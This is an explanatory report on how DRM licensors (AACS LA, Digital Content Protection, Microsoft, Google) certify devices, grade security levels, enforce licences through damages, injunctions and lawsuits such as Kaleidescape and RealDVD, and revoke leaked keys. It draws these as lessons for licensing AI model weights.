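| After a later flaw | The certificate stands unless the test body erred or the maker misrepresented something | Compromised clients can lose access to new content | Google can revoke the device's access |

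### What a pass-or-fail test can settle

Pass-or-fail tests suit compliance rules because they describe what a player must do in a known situation. A player has a limited number of outputs and a disc has a limited number of settings, so a laboratory can test every combination that matters. Another laboratory with the same discs should get the same result. AACS LA can therefore reasonably attach legal protection to a pass, and an arbitrator can settle a dispute within a month.

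Resistance to attack is much harder to establish this way, because a robustness rule covers every attack possible with a given class of tools. If a tester spends a week using a debugger on a player and fails to find the keys, a better tester might still have found them in a day. An open-ended penetration test therefore fits badly with AACS LA's demand for reproducible results.

A known attack, such as copying a player's memory chip and searching the copy for device keys, can still become a test. AACS LA planned for such tests by allowing itself to change the criteria to reflect "testable issues arising from breach/hack incidents". It must first notify all makers and studios and allow 30 days for comment. The change then normally takes effect 90 days after a further notice, but makers that have to redesign a product can get up to 18 months. Attackers may be using another method by then.

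Makers can also obtain the criteria in advance and prepare for the test. This does no harm with compliance rules, because a player designed to pass a thorough test of its outputs will have the right outputs. But it weakens a test of robustness, because a player designed to resist ten known attacks may still be vulnerable to an eleventh.

Expert review covers some of what these tests miss. A reviewer can see from the design that keys pass through ordinary memory, without having to extract them, which is presumably why Microsoft's checklist begins with design and code reviews and why AACS2 calls for a consultant. But two good reviewers can disagree, so their opinions are a weaker basis for arbitration or a safe harbour than test results. VESA, the standards body for the DisplayPort connection, warns makers that its own HDCP tests do not address every requirement and that passing all of them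 earns no certification.

Robustness results go out of date faster than compliance results. An unmodified player will treat its outputs the same way in ten years, but its keys will become easier to extract as tools improve. A data centre that holds model weights would be harder still to certify, because its operator constantly replaces machines, updates software and hires staff, so there is no fixed unit to test. A site assessment, like those the US defence department requires of some contractors, would describe the data centre only as it stood on the day of the inspection. The developer would have to repeat the assessment regularly, and any safe harbour would have to end when the assessment went out of date.

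## How did security levels decide which devices got which content?

A streaming service relies on the device certificate in a phone or television rather than inspecting the device itself. The certificate is a signed credential that identifies the product and gives its security level, which the maker obtained through certification. The service's server reads the level whenever someone starts a film. The level determines which content keys the device can receive, and those keys determine the picture resolution.

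### Where the film is decrypted

To play a film, a device decrypts the video with the content key, then turns the compressed data into pictures for the screen. An attacker might steal the key during the first step or copy the video during the second. The security levels in PlayReady and Widevine depend mainly on whether these steps happen inside a trusted execution environment.

Rafi, Shepherd and Markantonakis (2023), in *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems*, define Widevine's three levels. An L1 device decrypts and decodes the film inside the trusted execution environment. An L2 device decrypts the film there but decodes it outside. An L3 device relies on software alone. PlayReady has two levels for commercial films. ExpressPlay's *Microsoft® PlayReady DRM*, a vendor's guide, describes SL2000 devices as protected mostly by software, although some also use hardware for part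 of the cryptography. SL3000 devices must run the core DRM functions in the trusted execution environment.

| Level | Decryption | Video processing |
|---|---|---|
| Widevine L1 | Trusted execution environment | Trusted execution environment |
| Widevine L2 | Trusted execution environment | Ordinary memory |
| Widevine L3 | Software | Ordinary memory |
| PlayReady SL3000 | Trusted execution environment | Trusted execution environment |
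| PlayReady SL2000 | Mostly software | Mostly software |

The strongest devices have the highest number in PlayReady and the lowest in Widevine. Widevine's L2 is rare. Fora Soft, a video software company, explains that once a manufacturer has paid for a trusted execution environment, it costs comparatively little to protect the video processing too and reach L1.

An owner can also lower a device's level. An L1 phone checks the signature on each piece of software as it starts, and Fora Soft says that unlocking this process to take full control reduces the phone to L3. The phone and its apps still work, but the owner will probably lose access to HD films.

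### One film, two requests

Suppose a service offers a film in standard definition, high definition and 4K, and encrypts each version with its own key. Every viewer downloads the same encrypted files, so the service controls access through the keys. It uses the default minimum Widevine security levels in Nagra's *Security Services Platform Documentation*, which are L3 for standard and high definition and L1 for 4K.

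A subscriber opens the film on an L1 phone. The app finds the identifiers of the three keys in the film's metadata. The phone's Widevine software puts them in a request with the phone's certificate, and the app forwards the request to the licence server. The server verifies the signature on the certificate, reads the phone's level, and compares L1 with the minimum for each key. The phone meets all three minimums, so the server encrypts the keys for that phone and sends them in a licence. The phone decrypts them inside its trusted execution environment and starts the film.

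The subscriber then opens the same film in a laptop browser with L3. The server follows the same steps but includes only the keys for standard and high definition. The viewer need not see an error message, because a player can automatically fall back to a version the device is allowed to play, according to Bitmovin's *Widevine Security Levels in Depth*. If the service had also set L1 as the minimum for high definition, the laptop would have received standard definition. If the request had contained no readable level, Nagra's server would have assigned the device a level of 5, which is too weak for any of the three versions.

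PlayReady adds a second check on the device. Microsoft's *License and Policies* explains that each licence contains one content key and a minimum security level of 150 (for test devices), 2000 or 3000. A device must refuse to use a licence whose minimum is above its own level. An attacker who controls the device's software could ignore this rule, so it is safer for the server never to send the key to a device below the minimum.

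Services do not always withhold the 4K key from devices that aren't allowed to play 4K. Microsoft's *How to Migrate from Previous Versions of the PK and Server* gives services two ways to keep software-protected devices from playing the highest resolution. They can use a separate key for each resolution, or they can send the device a licence that sets the maximum resolution it may decode. If all the versions share a key, a device with a maximum resolution still has the key to the 4K version, and only its compliance with the limit prevents it from playing that version. Anyone who extracted the key could decrypt every version. With separate keys, extracting a device's keys exposes only the versions it was already allowed to play.

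A film's key also needs the same minimum security level in every DRM system that delivers it. Otherwise, if a service sends one 4K key to televisions through PlayReady and to phones through Widevine, an attacker could pick the weaker route. Microsoft's *Media Services PlayReady license templates*, written for a cloud service that Microsoft has since retired, limits this risk. Once a policy lets SL3000 devices receive a key, the service can add only other SL3000 options or Widevine L1 options to that policy. The soundtrack needs a separate key at SL2000 or below, or no encryption, so it can have much weaker protection than the picture.

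Some services make the opposite mistake and withhold high-quality content from devices secure enough to receive it. Microsoft warned that older servers might accept only devices whose level was exactly 2000, because they used that number to tell commercial devices from test devices. Such a server would reject a new SL3000 television. Fora Soft describes a similar mistake on websites that don't request a specific protection strength from the browser. A phone capable of L1 may then run at L3 and receive only the keys for lower-quality content.

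### Who sets the minimum?

The streaming service sets the minimum security level on its server, but it usually has to meet the device requirements in its studio contracts. A studio can ask for more protection for a 4K version or a film that has just left cinemas. Microsoft's migration guide tells services to decide how their policies should differ between software and hardware devices, and adds that studio requirements may drive those decisions.

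Studios also have a common reference, the *Specification for Enhanced Content Protection*. MovieLabs, the research consortium that the six major studios set up in 2005, first published it in 2013. MovieLabs' *Distribution Technology* describes it as a common target for protecting Ultra HD, the consumer name for 4K. The specification covers the DRM system, the device and the whole delivery chain, including hardware protection, a secure video path, revocation, watermarking and certification. MovieLabs (2024) announced version 1.4, which adds guidance on the practices of operators, the companies that run the services.

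The specification is guidance, and nobody has to sign it to obtain keys. Copyright and Technology's *MovieLabs Releases Best Practices for Video Content Protection* (2013) attributes this partly to antitrust law, which lets competing studios do early research together but not develop proprietary technology through their consortium. The specification therefore leaves the binding decision to each studio, which "will determine individually which practices are prerequisites" for distributing its films. As a result, two studios could require different levels for the same television.

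Copyright and Technology predicted that this would weaken the result, because device makers and services would treat the specification as the most a studio could ask for and bargain down from there, especially over expensive or inconvenient features such as regular software replacement. Blu-ray player makers had already refused some of the costlier protections, and some studios had let them. The article did note that this approach would be faster, since a licensing body could take several years to produce a specification that manufacturers could use.

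Studios seem to have kept their demand for hardware protection in 4K through the negotiations. The Register (2013) thought the specification was meant to keep general-purpose computers and tablets from playing 4K until they adopted such protection. Thirteen years later, computers can play 4K from Netflix, but only with qualifying hardware. Advanced Television credits the specification with speeding up 4K's arrival by giving hardware and software suppliers a common set of practices. Studios had more leverage over 4K than they would have had over ordinary HD, because they could withhold 4K without taking anything away from existing customers.

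### The same grade, different pictures

A security level describes how a device protects a film, but it need not determine which films the device gets. Google once combined the two. Its *How to determine if Android device is security Level 1* describes an older version of Widevine that reports a working L3 device as approved for standard definition only. Services now decide for themselves which content a device gets, and their choices differ.

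Streaming services can set different resolution limits for browsers at the same Widevine level, L3. As of November 2026, according to Fora Soft, Netflix allows up to 1080p (full HD) in Chrome on a Mac, while Disney+ allows only up to 720p in any computer browser. A service can also change its limit while the level stays the same. Netflix once listed a limit of 720p for Chrome and Firefox on Linux, but by November 2026 the limit was 1080p, though both browsers were still at L3.

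Android Authority (2026) reported in August that Chrome on Windows could now play Netflix in 4K, as Microsoft's Edge browser already could. The viewer needs Windows 11, a suitable processor or graphics chip, and a screen that supports version 2.2 of HDCP, which protects the video sent over the cable. Fora Soft explains that Chrome gets hardware protection on Windows through Microsoft's PlayReady SL3000, because Google's own DRM, Widevine, has no hardware level there. On a Mac, where Chrome has only Widevine L3, the limit remained 1080p.

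This separation is useful because the licensor does not need to know what each film is worth. It also means a licensor can run a careful grading scheme and still have no say over a service that ignores the grades. Two groups of researchers have tested whether services enforce them.

### An old phone and ten streaming apps

In *WideLeak* (2022), Patat, Sabt and Fouque tested whether streaming apps would still send content to a phone that no longer received security updates. They used a Nexus 5, a 2013 phone that ran Widevine at L3. Its Widevine software was version 3.1.0, when the current version was 15.0. They installed ten popular apps, logged in with valid accounts and tried to play films while monitoring the phone's calls to Widevine.

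Seven of the ten apps played protected films: Netflix, Amazon Prime Video, Hulu, Showtime and three French services. Disney+, HBO Max and Starz refused to set up Widevine on the phone and delivered no keys, so Patat and colleagues concluded that Google had revoked the phone. The other seven had apparently overridden the revocation, and the researchers concluded that many services cared more about reaching customers than about applying Widevine's revocation rules.

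The levels did limit what the phone received. None of the seven apps gave it HD video. When the researchers broke the phone's software protection, they recovered films from six of the seven services. The exception was Amazon, because it used its own built-in copy of Widevine on L3 devices. The recovered films were no larger than 960 by 540 pixels, one-sixteenth the pixel count of 4K. The researchers found that services used different keys for different resolutions, so stealing a key from the old phone did not unlock the better versions.

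Services protected sound much less consistently. Netflix, myCanal and Salto sent their soundtracks unencrypted, and only Amazon clearly followed Widevine's recommendation to use different keys for sound and video. Subtitles were unencrypted wherever the researchers could check them. The services had apparently concentrated on protecting the video, the most valuable part of the film, although Netflix told the researchers it had been unaware that its sound was unencrypted.

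The study covers one phone model and ten apps, so seven in ten is not an estimate for streaming services in general. The researchers could not include more apps partly because some required a local bank account. Their result on resolution is for Android phones and may not hold for computers. They noted that a public software project had obtained 1080p from Netflix in an L3 browser, which suggested to them that Netflix did not check browsers strongly at the time.

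A later study, *Narrowbeer* by Roudot and Sabt, demonstrated a practical attack on the software-only version of Widevine that Google supplies for desktop browsers. It shows that L3 is weak on computers as well as on abandoned phones, though not that any service ignored a device's security level. Google can replace browser software more easily than software on a phone like the Nexus 5, which no longer received updates. Fora Soft reports that Widevine issued a mandatory update for desktop browsers in October 2025 and cut off the old versions the following January.

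### Software protection on Windows

Security Explorations, a research lab that studies pay-TV security, tested PlayReady on Windows 10 and 11. Its *Microsoft Warbird and PMP* covers five services: Canal+ Online, Netflix, HBO Max, Amazon Prime Video and SkyShowtime. In 2024 tests, none of them required hardware protection on Windows. Even on a computer capable of hardware protection, the owner could turn it off and still receive films through the software version. All the licences the lab received were at SL2000.

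The lab then obtained content keys for all five services from the software version. It confirmed the keys with the digital signature that PlayReady attaches to each licence, and it decrypted 1080p films from Canal+. Security Explorations had a commercial interest in the work and had told Microsoft it would share further details only under a paid agreement. Its central finding is still credible because a wrong key would have failed the signature check. According to the lab, none of the services clearly confirmed or denied that the keys were real. Amazon said it had no evidence that anyone had used the technique against Prime Video.

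Microsoft says software-based (SL2000) PlayReady devices are approved for 720p and 1080p, and it created SL3000 mainly for higher-quality video and films released early. The lab's results show that the protection on the approved lower tier had failed, and that this tier contained full HD copies of major films, including *Oppenheimer*. The lab did not report getting 4K video from the software version. Its results therefore don't prove that the services broke the rules, since a service that sends a 1080p film to an SL2000 computer is following Microsoft's division.

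A stolen content key can also keep working after the licence expires. One film on Canal+ had a licence period of a month, but the lab received the same content key in March and again in May 2024. Patat and colleagues had found that services used the same keys for all their subscribers. A key that one dishonest subscriber takes from a computer can therefore decrypt that version of the film for everyone, possibly for months.

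### Why the weak levels survive

Security levels give device makers a reason to spend money on hardware, because a television that cannot play 4K films is hard to sell as a 4K television. Browser makers faced the same pressure, as Google's use of PlayReady in Chrome shows. Patat and colleagues found that the hardware version of Widevine was widely used on Android, where trusted execution environments became mandatory with Android 7.

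A service has a different reason to keep serving weak devices. If it requires L1 for every film, it loses subscribers who watch on ordinary laptops or old phones, and it sees that loss at once in cancellations and complaints. The benefit of requiring L1 is harder to see, because a film that leaks from one service often leaks from another. Security Explorations put Windows 10's share of Windows computers at 69% in March 2024, and many of those machines could not upgrade to Windows 11. A service that refused all Windows 10 computers would have lost a large audience.

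Default settings can also favour reach. In instructions for an earlier Windows DRM system, Microsoft (2007) told content owners that they could require a minimum security level for the software behind a player. The default was zero, so owners who left it unchanged did not exclude any players on this basis.

Studios can, in principle, limit which devices receive their films. Security Explorations quotes a notice in Sky's terms that content owners may require the service to do this if PlayReady fails to protect their content. But a studio also earns money from the subscribers it would cut off. In practice, the compromise is to let nearly every device play something and reserve the best version for those with hardware-based protection.

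### What the weaker tier receives

This compromise works when a leak from the weak tier does much less damage than a leak from the strong one. Nobody can restore the detail of a 4K original from a low-resolution copy like those recovered from the Nexus 5, so if such a copy leaks, the studio can still sell the better version to people who care about picture quality.

The difference is smaller at 1080p, which many viewers find good enough. For them, a leaked 1080p copy almost completely replaces the 4K version, so the stronger protection on the 4K key prevents little loss for the studio. It would prevent even less for a film that had just left cinemas, when people mainly want to see the story. Studios can grade films by how recent they are as well as by resolution, and keep early releases off weak devices. Microsoft and MovieLabs both treat early releases as a reason for higher protection.

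Content in a tier is only as secure as the weakest device admitted to that tier. If a service sends the same 1080p key to a million L1 phones and one vulnerable laptop, an attacker will target the laptop, however secure the phones are.

A developer that graded its partners by security would therefore have to give the weaker ones a less capable model. Stricter limits on how a weak partner may use the best model would not be enough, because a thief who copied the weights could ignore them. A compressed copy would not help much either if it could do nearly everything the original could. Like a 1080p film, it would be smaller than the best version but good enough for most people who might steal it.

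## What could a licensor do when a licensee broke the rules?

Certificates and security levels depend on makers keeping promises that a licensor can't fully check in advance. When a maker breaks a promise, the licensor has to find the breach, send written notice and usually wait 30 days for the maker to fix it. After that, the licensor can end the licence, ask a court to stop sales or claim damages. It may also be able to revoke a product's keys under separate rules.

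### Finding the breach

Anyone can buy a Blu-ray player, and the AACS and HDCP contracts confirm that the licensor may buy products on the open market and examine them. Eligible film studios may do the same under section 9.2 of AACS LA's agreement.

If AACS LA or a studio believes in good faith that a design breaks the rules, it can ask for a closer inspection. The maker must give an independent expert a sample, the service manual, design diagrams and the compiled program. The party that asked for the inspection pays for it, and the maker can reject an expert only on reasonable grounds. The maker can withhold its source code and the detailed description of its chips, and it can dispute the expert's opinion in court. AACS LA and the studios can use this procedure only once for each design.

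Section 9.2 also gives the expert no permission to decompile the program. The robustness rules list decompilers among the tools that a player must withstand, so an attacker might use a tool that the expert has no contractual right to use. This would matter for a playback program whose maker has hidden the keys in its code, but not for the cheap player described earlier, whose keys anyone can read from a memory chip.

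Digital Content Protection can demand less technical detail about HDCP products. The maker must supply a sample on request and the service manual once per model, and anything more is voluntary. Section 11.2 of the HDCP licence also lets the licensor audit a maker's books, records and processes, but only to check that the maker sold components to permitted buyers and paid the right fees.

Some breaches leave no trace in the product. AACS LA requires makers to keep their most confidential material, including secret keys, in a locked safe or in comparably secure electronic storage. They must log every visit and notify AACS LA before giving access to more than three named people per product category. Yet section 9.2 does not let anyone enter the factory to inspect the safe. AACS LA relies on makers to report leaks. To encourage reporting, it exempts a maker from fixed damages for breach of confidentiality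 if the maker reports the leak promptly and the leak did not materially harm the system's security.

A data centre that holds model weights is more like the safe than the player, because a developer cannot buy one in a shop and take it apart. The developer would need a contractual right to enter and inspect the site.

### Thirty days to stop

AACS LA defines a cure for a non-compliant product leniently. The maker must stop shipping the product as soon as is commercially reasonable, and no later than 30 days after the notice. Until then, it may ship the product only at its usual rate. It does not have to recall or repair players it has already sold.

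If a maker keeps releasing non-compliant products after earlier notices, AACS LA can terminate the licence without giving it time to cure the latest breach, even if it cured every earlier one. The same applies to a maker that repeatedly sends components to unauthorised buyers. AACS LA does not specify how many breaches make a pattern, so a maker with two breaches could reasonably argue that it still has 30 days to cure the second.

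It is less clear whether stopping shipments also protects the maker from damages. Section 7.1.4, which concerns termination, treats the breach as cured "for purposes of this Section 7.1.4 only". On a strict reading, the maker would keep its licence but still owe damages. However, section 9.4, on damages, gives the maker the same opportunity to cure the breach as it has before termination. It then sets a separate liability for makers that cured a breach whose effects still led to revocation, which would make little sense if makers already owed the full sum for a cured breach. The better reading is that a maker that stops in time owes no liquidated damages (sums fixed in advance in the contract).

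The HDCP licence also gives the licensee 30 days to cure a material breach. If the licensee fails, the licensor, Digital Content Protection, can give a second notice that ends the licence 30 days later. It can terminate at once if the breach cannot be cured. But the licence does not define stopping shipments as a cure, and its damages clause has no cure period, so a licensee can owe money for products it has already stopped selling.

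### Losing the licence

Only AACS LA, not the studios, can terminate an AACS licence for a maker's breach. The maker must then stop making and selling licensed products, and return or destroy its unused keys within 30 days. It does not get the 90 days to sell finished stock that makers get when their licences expire. Digital Content Protection makes the same distinction. Players already in people's homes keep working, because termination does not affect the keys inside them.

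Termination also exposes an AACS maker to patent claims. While the contract lasts, the companies that license their patents for AACS promise not to use them against a player merely because it breaks the compliance rules. That promise ends if AACS LA terminates the contract for breach.

Losing the licence could put a firm that mainly makes disc players out of business, so the threat of termination should be a strong deterrent. But termination is too severe for a small breach by a large manufacturer, because it would remove popular players from a market that the studios want to keep supplied.

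### Asking a court to stop sales

An injunction can stop a maker from selling a product while leaving its licence in place. AACS LA or a studio must first give the maker the same notice and chance to cure the breach that termination requires. Digital Content Protection can also seek an injunction against a maker that repeatedly releases non-compliant products and corrects them only after notice.

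A court will usually ask why money would not be enough. The licensors tried to settle this in advance by having makers agree that some breaches cause lasting harm. AACS and HDCP licensees accept that money "may not" compensate for such a breach. The DVD licence is firmer, stating that the injury "will be irreparable". The Kaleidescape case, described below, tested that wording.

### What a breach costs

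A maker owes AACS LA fixed damages of $8 million for a material breach of the compliance or robustness rules that involves products failing to protect AACS or its films. It owes the same amount for sending a component that contains a device key to an unauthorised buyer. A serious breach of confidentiality costs $1 million, and a breach of the watermark rules costs $1 million per design. For most other material breaches, the maker pays AACS LA's actual losses up to $8 million.

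Digital Content Protection instead takes the maker's profits on the non-compliant product, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $8 million. Both licensors count a series of substantially related events as a single breach, so a maker that sells a million defective players of one design would probably pay only once.

Suppose a maker earns $30 million in profit from a player that breaks the rules, and the breach is material. If the player breaks the AACS rules and the maker stops shipping within 30 days of notice, the maker probably owes no liquidated damages and keeps all $30 million. If it keeps shipping, it owes $8 million and keeps $22 million. If the player breaks the HDCP rules instead, the maker owes $8 million whether or not it stops shipping. The table compares this with a smaller maker that earns $3 million, leaving aside legal costs and lost future sales.

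| | Maker that earned $30 million | Maker that earned $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| AACS, stops within 30 days | Keeps $30 million | Keeps $3 million |
| AACS, does not stop | Keeps $22 million | Loses $5 million overall |
| HDCP, whether or not it stops | Keeps $22 million | Keeps nothing |

If the $30 million is one year's profit, the licensee would make roughly another $2.5 million during the 30 days of ordinary shipping that AACS LA allows after notice.

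If a maker cures its breach but AACS LA still has to revoke keys because of it, the maker owes the actual costs of the revocation, including any replacement keys for other licensees. A maker that failed to cure can halve the $8 million it owes by consenting to the revocation instead of going to arbitration.

The HDCP formula is fairer to small makers, because it takes away what they gained and seldom more. Neither formula does much to deter a large maker, which can break the rules, pay in full and still profit substantially. The threat of losing the licence and all the sales that depend on it should deter a large maker, but less so if it plans to leave the market anyway.

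Manufacturers had good reason to want a limit on liability, since none would sign a contract that made it liable for every pirated copy of every film. A fixed sum also spares the licensor from proving how many sales the studios lost because of a faulty player. But an $8 million limit would be far too low for model weights, given the cost of training a leading model.

### Studios that can sue

A studio that qualifies as a third-party beneficiary can enforce the AACS agreement against a maker without waiting for AACS LA. It can seek an injunction or the same liquidated damages over misdirected components, non-compliant products and harmful leaks of confidential information. It must notify the maker and AACS LA, which tells the other eligible studios. Those studios have 30 days to join the claim or lose their right to sue under the contract over that breach. The maker pays the damages only once,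 however many studios sue.

A studio would sue mainly to get a product off the market, since it does not profit from winning. The damages first cover its legal costs, and the rest goes to AACS LA to benefit licensees generally, for example through lower fees. If the studio loses, it must pay the maker's reasonable legal fees. To recover its own fees from the maker, it must prove a material breach, or a pattern of breaches, by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than US courts usually apply in civil cases.

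HDCP gives studios weaker remedies. They can seek injunctions but not damages, and the losing side pays at most $1 million of the winner's legal costs.

These rights are still useful, because makers sit alongside studios in the bodies that run some of the licences, and a licensor might hesitate to act against an important maker. Studios also keep any claims they have under copyright law and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that bans products designed to bypass copy protection. The contract's limits on damages do not apply to those claims. Makers, in turn, can enforce certain promises that studios make in their own agreements with AACS LA.

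### Kaleidescape

Kaleidescape, a Californian company, sold a home system that copied DVDs to a server and played them in any room. The system cost about $10,000, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. v. Kaleidescape, Inc* (2009). The copies stayed encrypted, and buyers had to promise to copy only discs they owned. But the original system could not distinguish owned discs from borrowed ones, so a customer could build a large library without buying any films.

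Kaleidescape knew before it signed the DVD licence that the secret specifications might forbid its product, according to the California Court of Appeal's decision in *DVD Copy v. Kaleidescape* (2009). One internal memo warned that a system that played films without the disc was "not going to cut it" with DVD CCA. The company signed anyway. DVD CCA then sent it two specifications for its type of product, along with the General Specifications, which went to every maker that received technical specifications.

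DVD CCA relied on two sections of the General Specifications to argue that the disc had to be in the player during playback. One stated only that CSS was intended to prevent casual users from making unauthorised copies. The other described how playback should work, but Kaleidescape's expert argued that it did not cover this kind of system.

Kaleidescape shipped its first systems to dealers in August 2003. DVD CCA told it to stop that December and sued a year later. Before the trial, DVD CCA dropped its claim for damages and asked only for a court order. In March 2007, just as the judge was about to hear evidence, Kaleidescape argued for the first time that the General Specifications were not part of the contract because the licence it had signed did not mention them by name.

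The trial judge agreed. He added that the terms were too indefinite to enforce and that DVD CCA had not shown irreparable harm. He did not decide whether the system broke the rules, although Kaleidescape's *California Court Rules against Consumers and Innovation in DVD Copy Control Trial* (2012) presents his decision as a finding that its products complied.

The Court of Appeal reversed this in August 2009. Kaleidescape had promised to follow specifications that it would receive after signing, and the General Specifications were no more secret than the two documents it accepted. The judges acknowledged that DVD CCA had offered the contract on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, but Kaleidescape had expected such a requirement. They sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether Kaleidescape had breached the contract. If it had, the trial court was to accept the licence's statement about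 irreparable harm unless money would have been an adequate remedy.

At the second trial, which began in November 2011, the two sides disagreed about harm. Kaleidescape said DVD CCA had admitted in writing that the system had not harmed any studio, but the new judge ruled against Kaleidescape. The judge relied extensively on DVD CCA's economic expert in finding that money could not adequately remedy the harm to DVD CCA, according to *DVD CCA v. Kaleidescape*, an account by Compass Lexecon, the firm that supplied the expert. In March 2012, the judge banned further sales of the DVD-copying system. He then refused to suspend the ban, Home Media Magazine reported, but the appeal court suspended it while Kaleidescape appealed again.

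The parties settled in June 2014. Under the terms that Kaleidescape (2014) announced, the company could keep selling its existing systems until the injunction took effect on 30 November that year. Customers who had already bought a system could continue to copy DVDs. The company's chief executive said in Residential Systems' *What Kaleidescape’s DVD CCA Lawsuit Settlement Means to Dealers* that Kaleidescape had also kept the right to repair and upgrade those systems.

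DVD CCA got its order almost 11 years after it first told Kaleidescape to stop. Installation International observed that much of the market had moved to Blu-ray and downloads by then. Kaleidescape's Blu-ray systems had always required the disc to be present. A sentence in the licence requiring the disc to be in the player during playback would have prevented most of the dispute. The two sides also argued about whether the rules applied at all, because DVD CCA had kept them secret until after the licence was signed. A licence for model weights could cause similar disputes if it banned "unauthorised copying" without saying whether a partner may keep a backup.

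### RealNetworks

Kaleidescape's victory in 2007 encouraged RealNetworks to test the same gap. RealNetworks began developing RealDVD after that ruling and treated Kaleidescape's system as a "blueprint", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The company signed the DVD licence around August 2007 and never told DVD CCA how it understood the contract. That November, a senior vice president wrote in an internal email that the licence had "failed to state that the disk must be present in the drive".

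RealDVD copied a film to a computer's hard drive, and a customer could buy extra licences to play the copy on up to five computers. RealNetworks encrypted the copies far more strongly than CSS did, but they played without the drive lock and handshake that CSS requires. Customers could therefore keep films from borrowed or rented discs, and the stronger encryption did not make up for breaking a rule about what users were allowed to do.

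The software went on sale on 30 September 2008. That same day, RealNetworks asked the federal court to declare it lawful, and the studios sued to stop it. The court halted sales on 3 October, and on 11 August 2009 it granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case ends.

According to EFF, a digital rights group, the judge's main reasoning was that the licence was clearly meant to forbid permanent copies. RealNetworks had gone beyond its licence, so it was effectively in the same position as someone selling an unlicensed program for copying DVDs. EFF added that large parts of the agreement were confidential, so outsiders could not easily judge whether she had read it correctly.

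RealNetworks also argued that the studios had broken competition law by refusing to license its product, but the court dismissed those claims in January 2010. The parties settled two months later. Loeb & Loeb's *RealNetworks, Inc. et al. v. DVD Copy Control Association* (2010) reports that the settlement included a permanent injunction against RealDVD and any similar product.

RealNetworks sold its product for three days and Kaleidescape sold its system for more than 11 years, although both companies had relied on much the same reading of the licence. The main difference was who sued and on what grounds. DVD CCA, acting alone, sued Kaleidescape for breach of contract, while the studios sued RealNetworks immediately and could also use the DMCA. The licence still mattered in the RealNetworks case because it determined which uses of CSS the studios had authorised. An AI developer could expect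 similar speed only if a statute gave model weights comparable protection.

RealNetworks and Kaleidescape both studied the rules closely and built products around what they saw as an omission. A licensee that thinks it has found a gap has good reason not to ask the licensor about it. A licence could reduce this problem by requiring partners to get written approval before using the technology in a new way, but the licensor would have to answer quickly. Kaleidescape's witnesses said they had found the licence hard to interpret and could get no help from DVD CCA.

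### LegendSky and the converter makers

A contract gives the licensor no direct claim against a company that never signed it. At the end of 2015, Digital Content Protection and the film studio Warner Bros. sued LegendSky, a Chinese hardware company, in a federal court in New York. They sued under the DMCA rather than a licence, alleging that LegendSky's HDFury boxes, which connect a player to a screen, removed the newer version of HDCP from 4K video. LegendSky replied that the boxes converted the newer version into an older one so that people could use their existing screens. The parties settled in 2016, so the court never decided whether this conversion counted as bypassing the protection.

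A converter needs valid HDCP keys to work. If the keys came from a licensed chip, the licensor, Digital Content Protection, may have a claim against the company that supplied the chip. It can use its audit right to find out who bought the chips, and it can claim up to $8 million in profits from a licensee that sold them improperly. These remedies depend on tracing the chips to a particular seller, which becomes harder after several resales. If the licensor can't trace them, it can still go to court and may be able to revoke the keys inside the converter.

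## What happened when licensed products leaked their keys?

A licensor that can't trace a leak to a particular company can still revoke the leaked key, which makes the key useless for future content. Revocation dates are known for only two of the five leaks described below, which span 1999 to 2025. One revocation took about three months and the other about two years, and in both cases attackers had a working replacement within a day.

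### How revocation works

A Blu-ray disc carries a media key block, which a player uses to calculate the media key. To revoke a player's device keys, AACS LA issues a new version of the block for future discs. Only players whose keys haven't been revoked can calculate the media key from the new version. Existing discs keep the old block, so the leaked keys will always open them. Owners of the affected player can watch new discs only if the maker sends them an update with new keys.

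HDCP revokes a device by having other devices block it. Each licensed device has a set of secret keys and a matching public number, called a key selection vector. The licensor puts the numbers of revoked devices on a list, which reaches players along with new films. A player then does not send protected video to any screen on the list.

Streaming services revoke devices through their licence servers. According to Microsoft's *What is PlayReady Revocation*, companies that run PlayReady servers must download the current revocation list once a week, and their servers deny licences to any device on it. A revoked device can lose access to old films as well as new ones, because it normally has to request a licence before playing either. But content keys that have already been extracted keep working until the service re-encrypts the films they unlock with new keys.

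Services can also decline to enforce a revocation. Since version 4.3 of the PlayReady server software, a service can set its server to ignore particular entries on the revocation list. Microsoft suggests that this may suit companies that both produce and distribute films and want more control over where their films go. Such a company mainly risks its own films, but a service that shows other companies' films would be putting those at risk, as seven Widevine services apparently did when they kept serving the old Nexus 5.

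### Grounds for revoking a key

AACS LA may revoke a key if someone has copied it into several devices without permission, made it public, lost it, stolen it or extracted it. It may also do so if a component containing the key never reached its licensed buyer, if someone has used a player to extract or distribute secret keys, or if the maker consents. The US National Security Agency, a court or another competent authority can order revocation. On most of these grounds, an eligible studio or rival maker can start the process by sending AACS LA a sworn statement of the facts. AACS LA may reject the statement without telling the maker only if its members unanimously find it inadequate.

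Digital Content Protection has fewer grounds for revocation under HDCP. It may revoke a device's number if someone has cloned the device's keys, if a leak, loss or theft has exposed them, or if an authority orders it.

Neither licensor may revoke keys for a breach of contract unless the breach caused one of the listed events, such as a leak. Digital Content Protection rules out revocation even when a whole product line fails to meet the HDCP specification. The maker has already been paid for the players it sold, so revocation would fall on the people who bought them, who could no longer watch new films. The limit also stops a licensor from threatening to disable a maker's products during an ordinary contract dispute.

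The cheap Blu-ray player with unencrypted device keys breaks the robustness rules, but AACS LA could not revoke its keys for that reason alone. It would have to use section 10.3.6, which covers keys that are about to leak. AACS LA would need to confirm the weakness, have a concrete and demonstrable way to exploit it, and reasonably find that unauthorised people were likely to do so soon. If the maker objected, an arbitrator would also have to find that the weakness broke the rules, which it plainly does. Neither side could use that finding in a later lawsuit over damages. Digital Content Protection has no equivalent power and would have to wait until a key leaked.

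Microsoft's *PlayReady Certificates and Certificate Authority* describes a broader authority to revoke certificates whenever necessary to keep the system working and secure. Even with that authority, Microsoft did not act quickly in the Canal+ case described below.

### Seventy-five days at the earliest

Suppose a device key from a Blu-ray player appears online and the maker disputes the revocation. AACS LA sends the maker a written notice, and the maker has 15 days to reply. A maker that wants to delay will object on the last day. The dispute then goes to a single arbitrator, who tries to finish within a month. Whoever wants the revocation must show that at least one of the grounds for it is more likely than not to apply. If the arbitrator agrees, AACS LA promptly sends out the revocation data, but nobody may sell discs or players containing it for another 30 days. The process takes about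 75 days from the notice if the arbitration starts at once and finishes on time.

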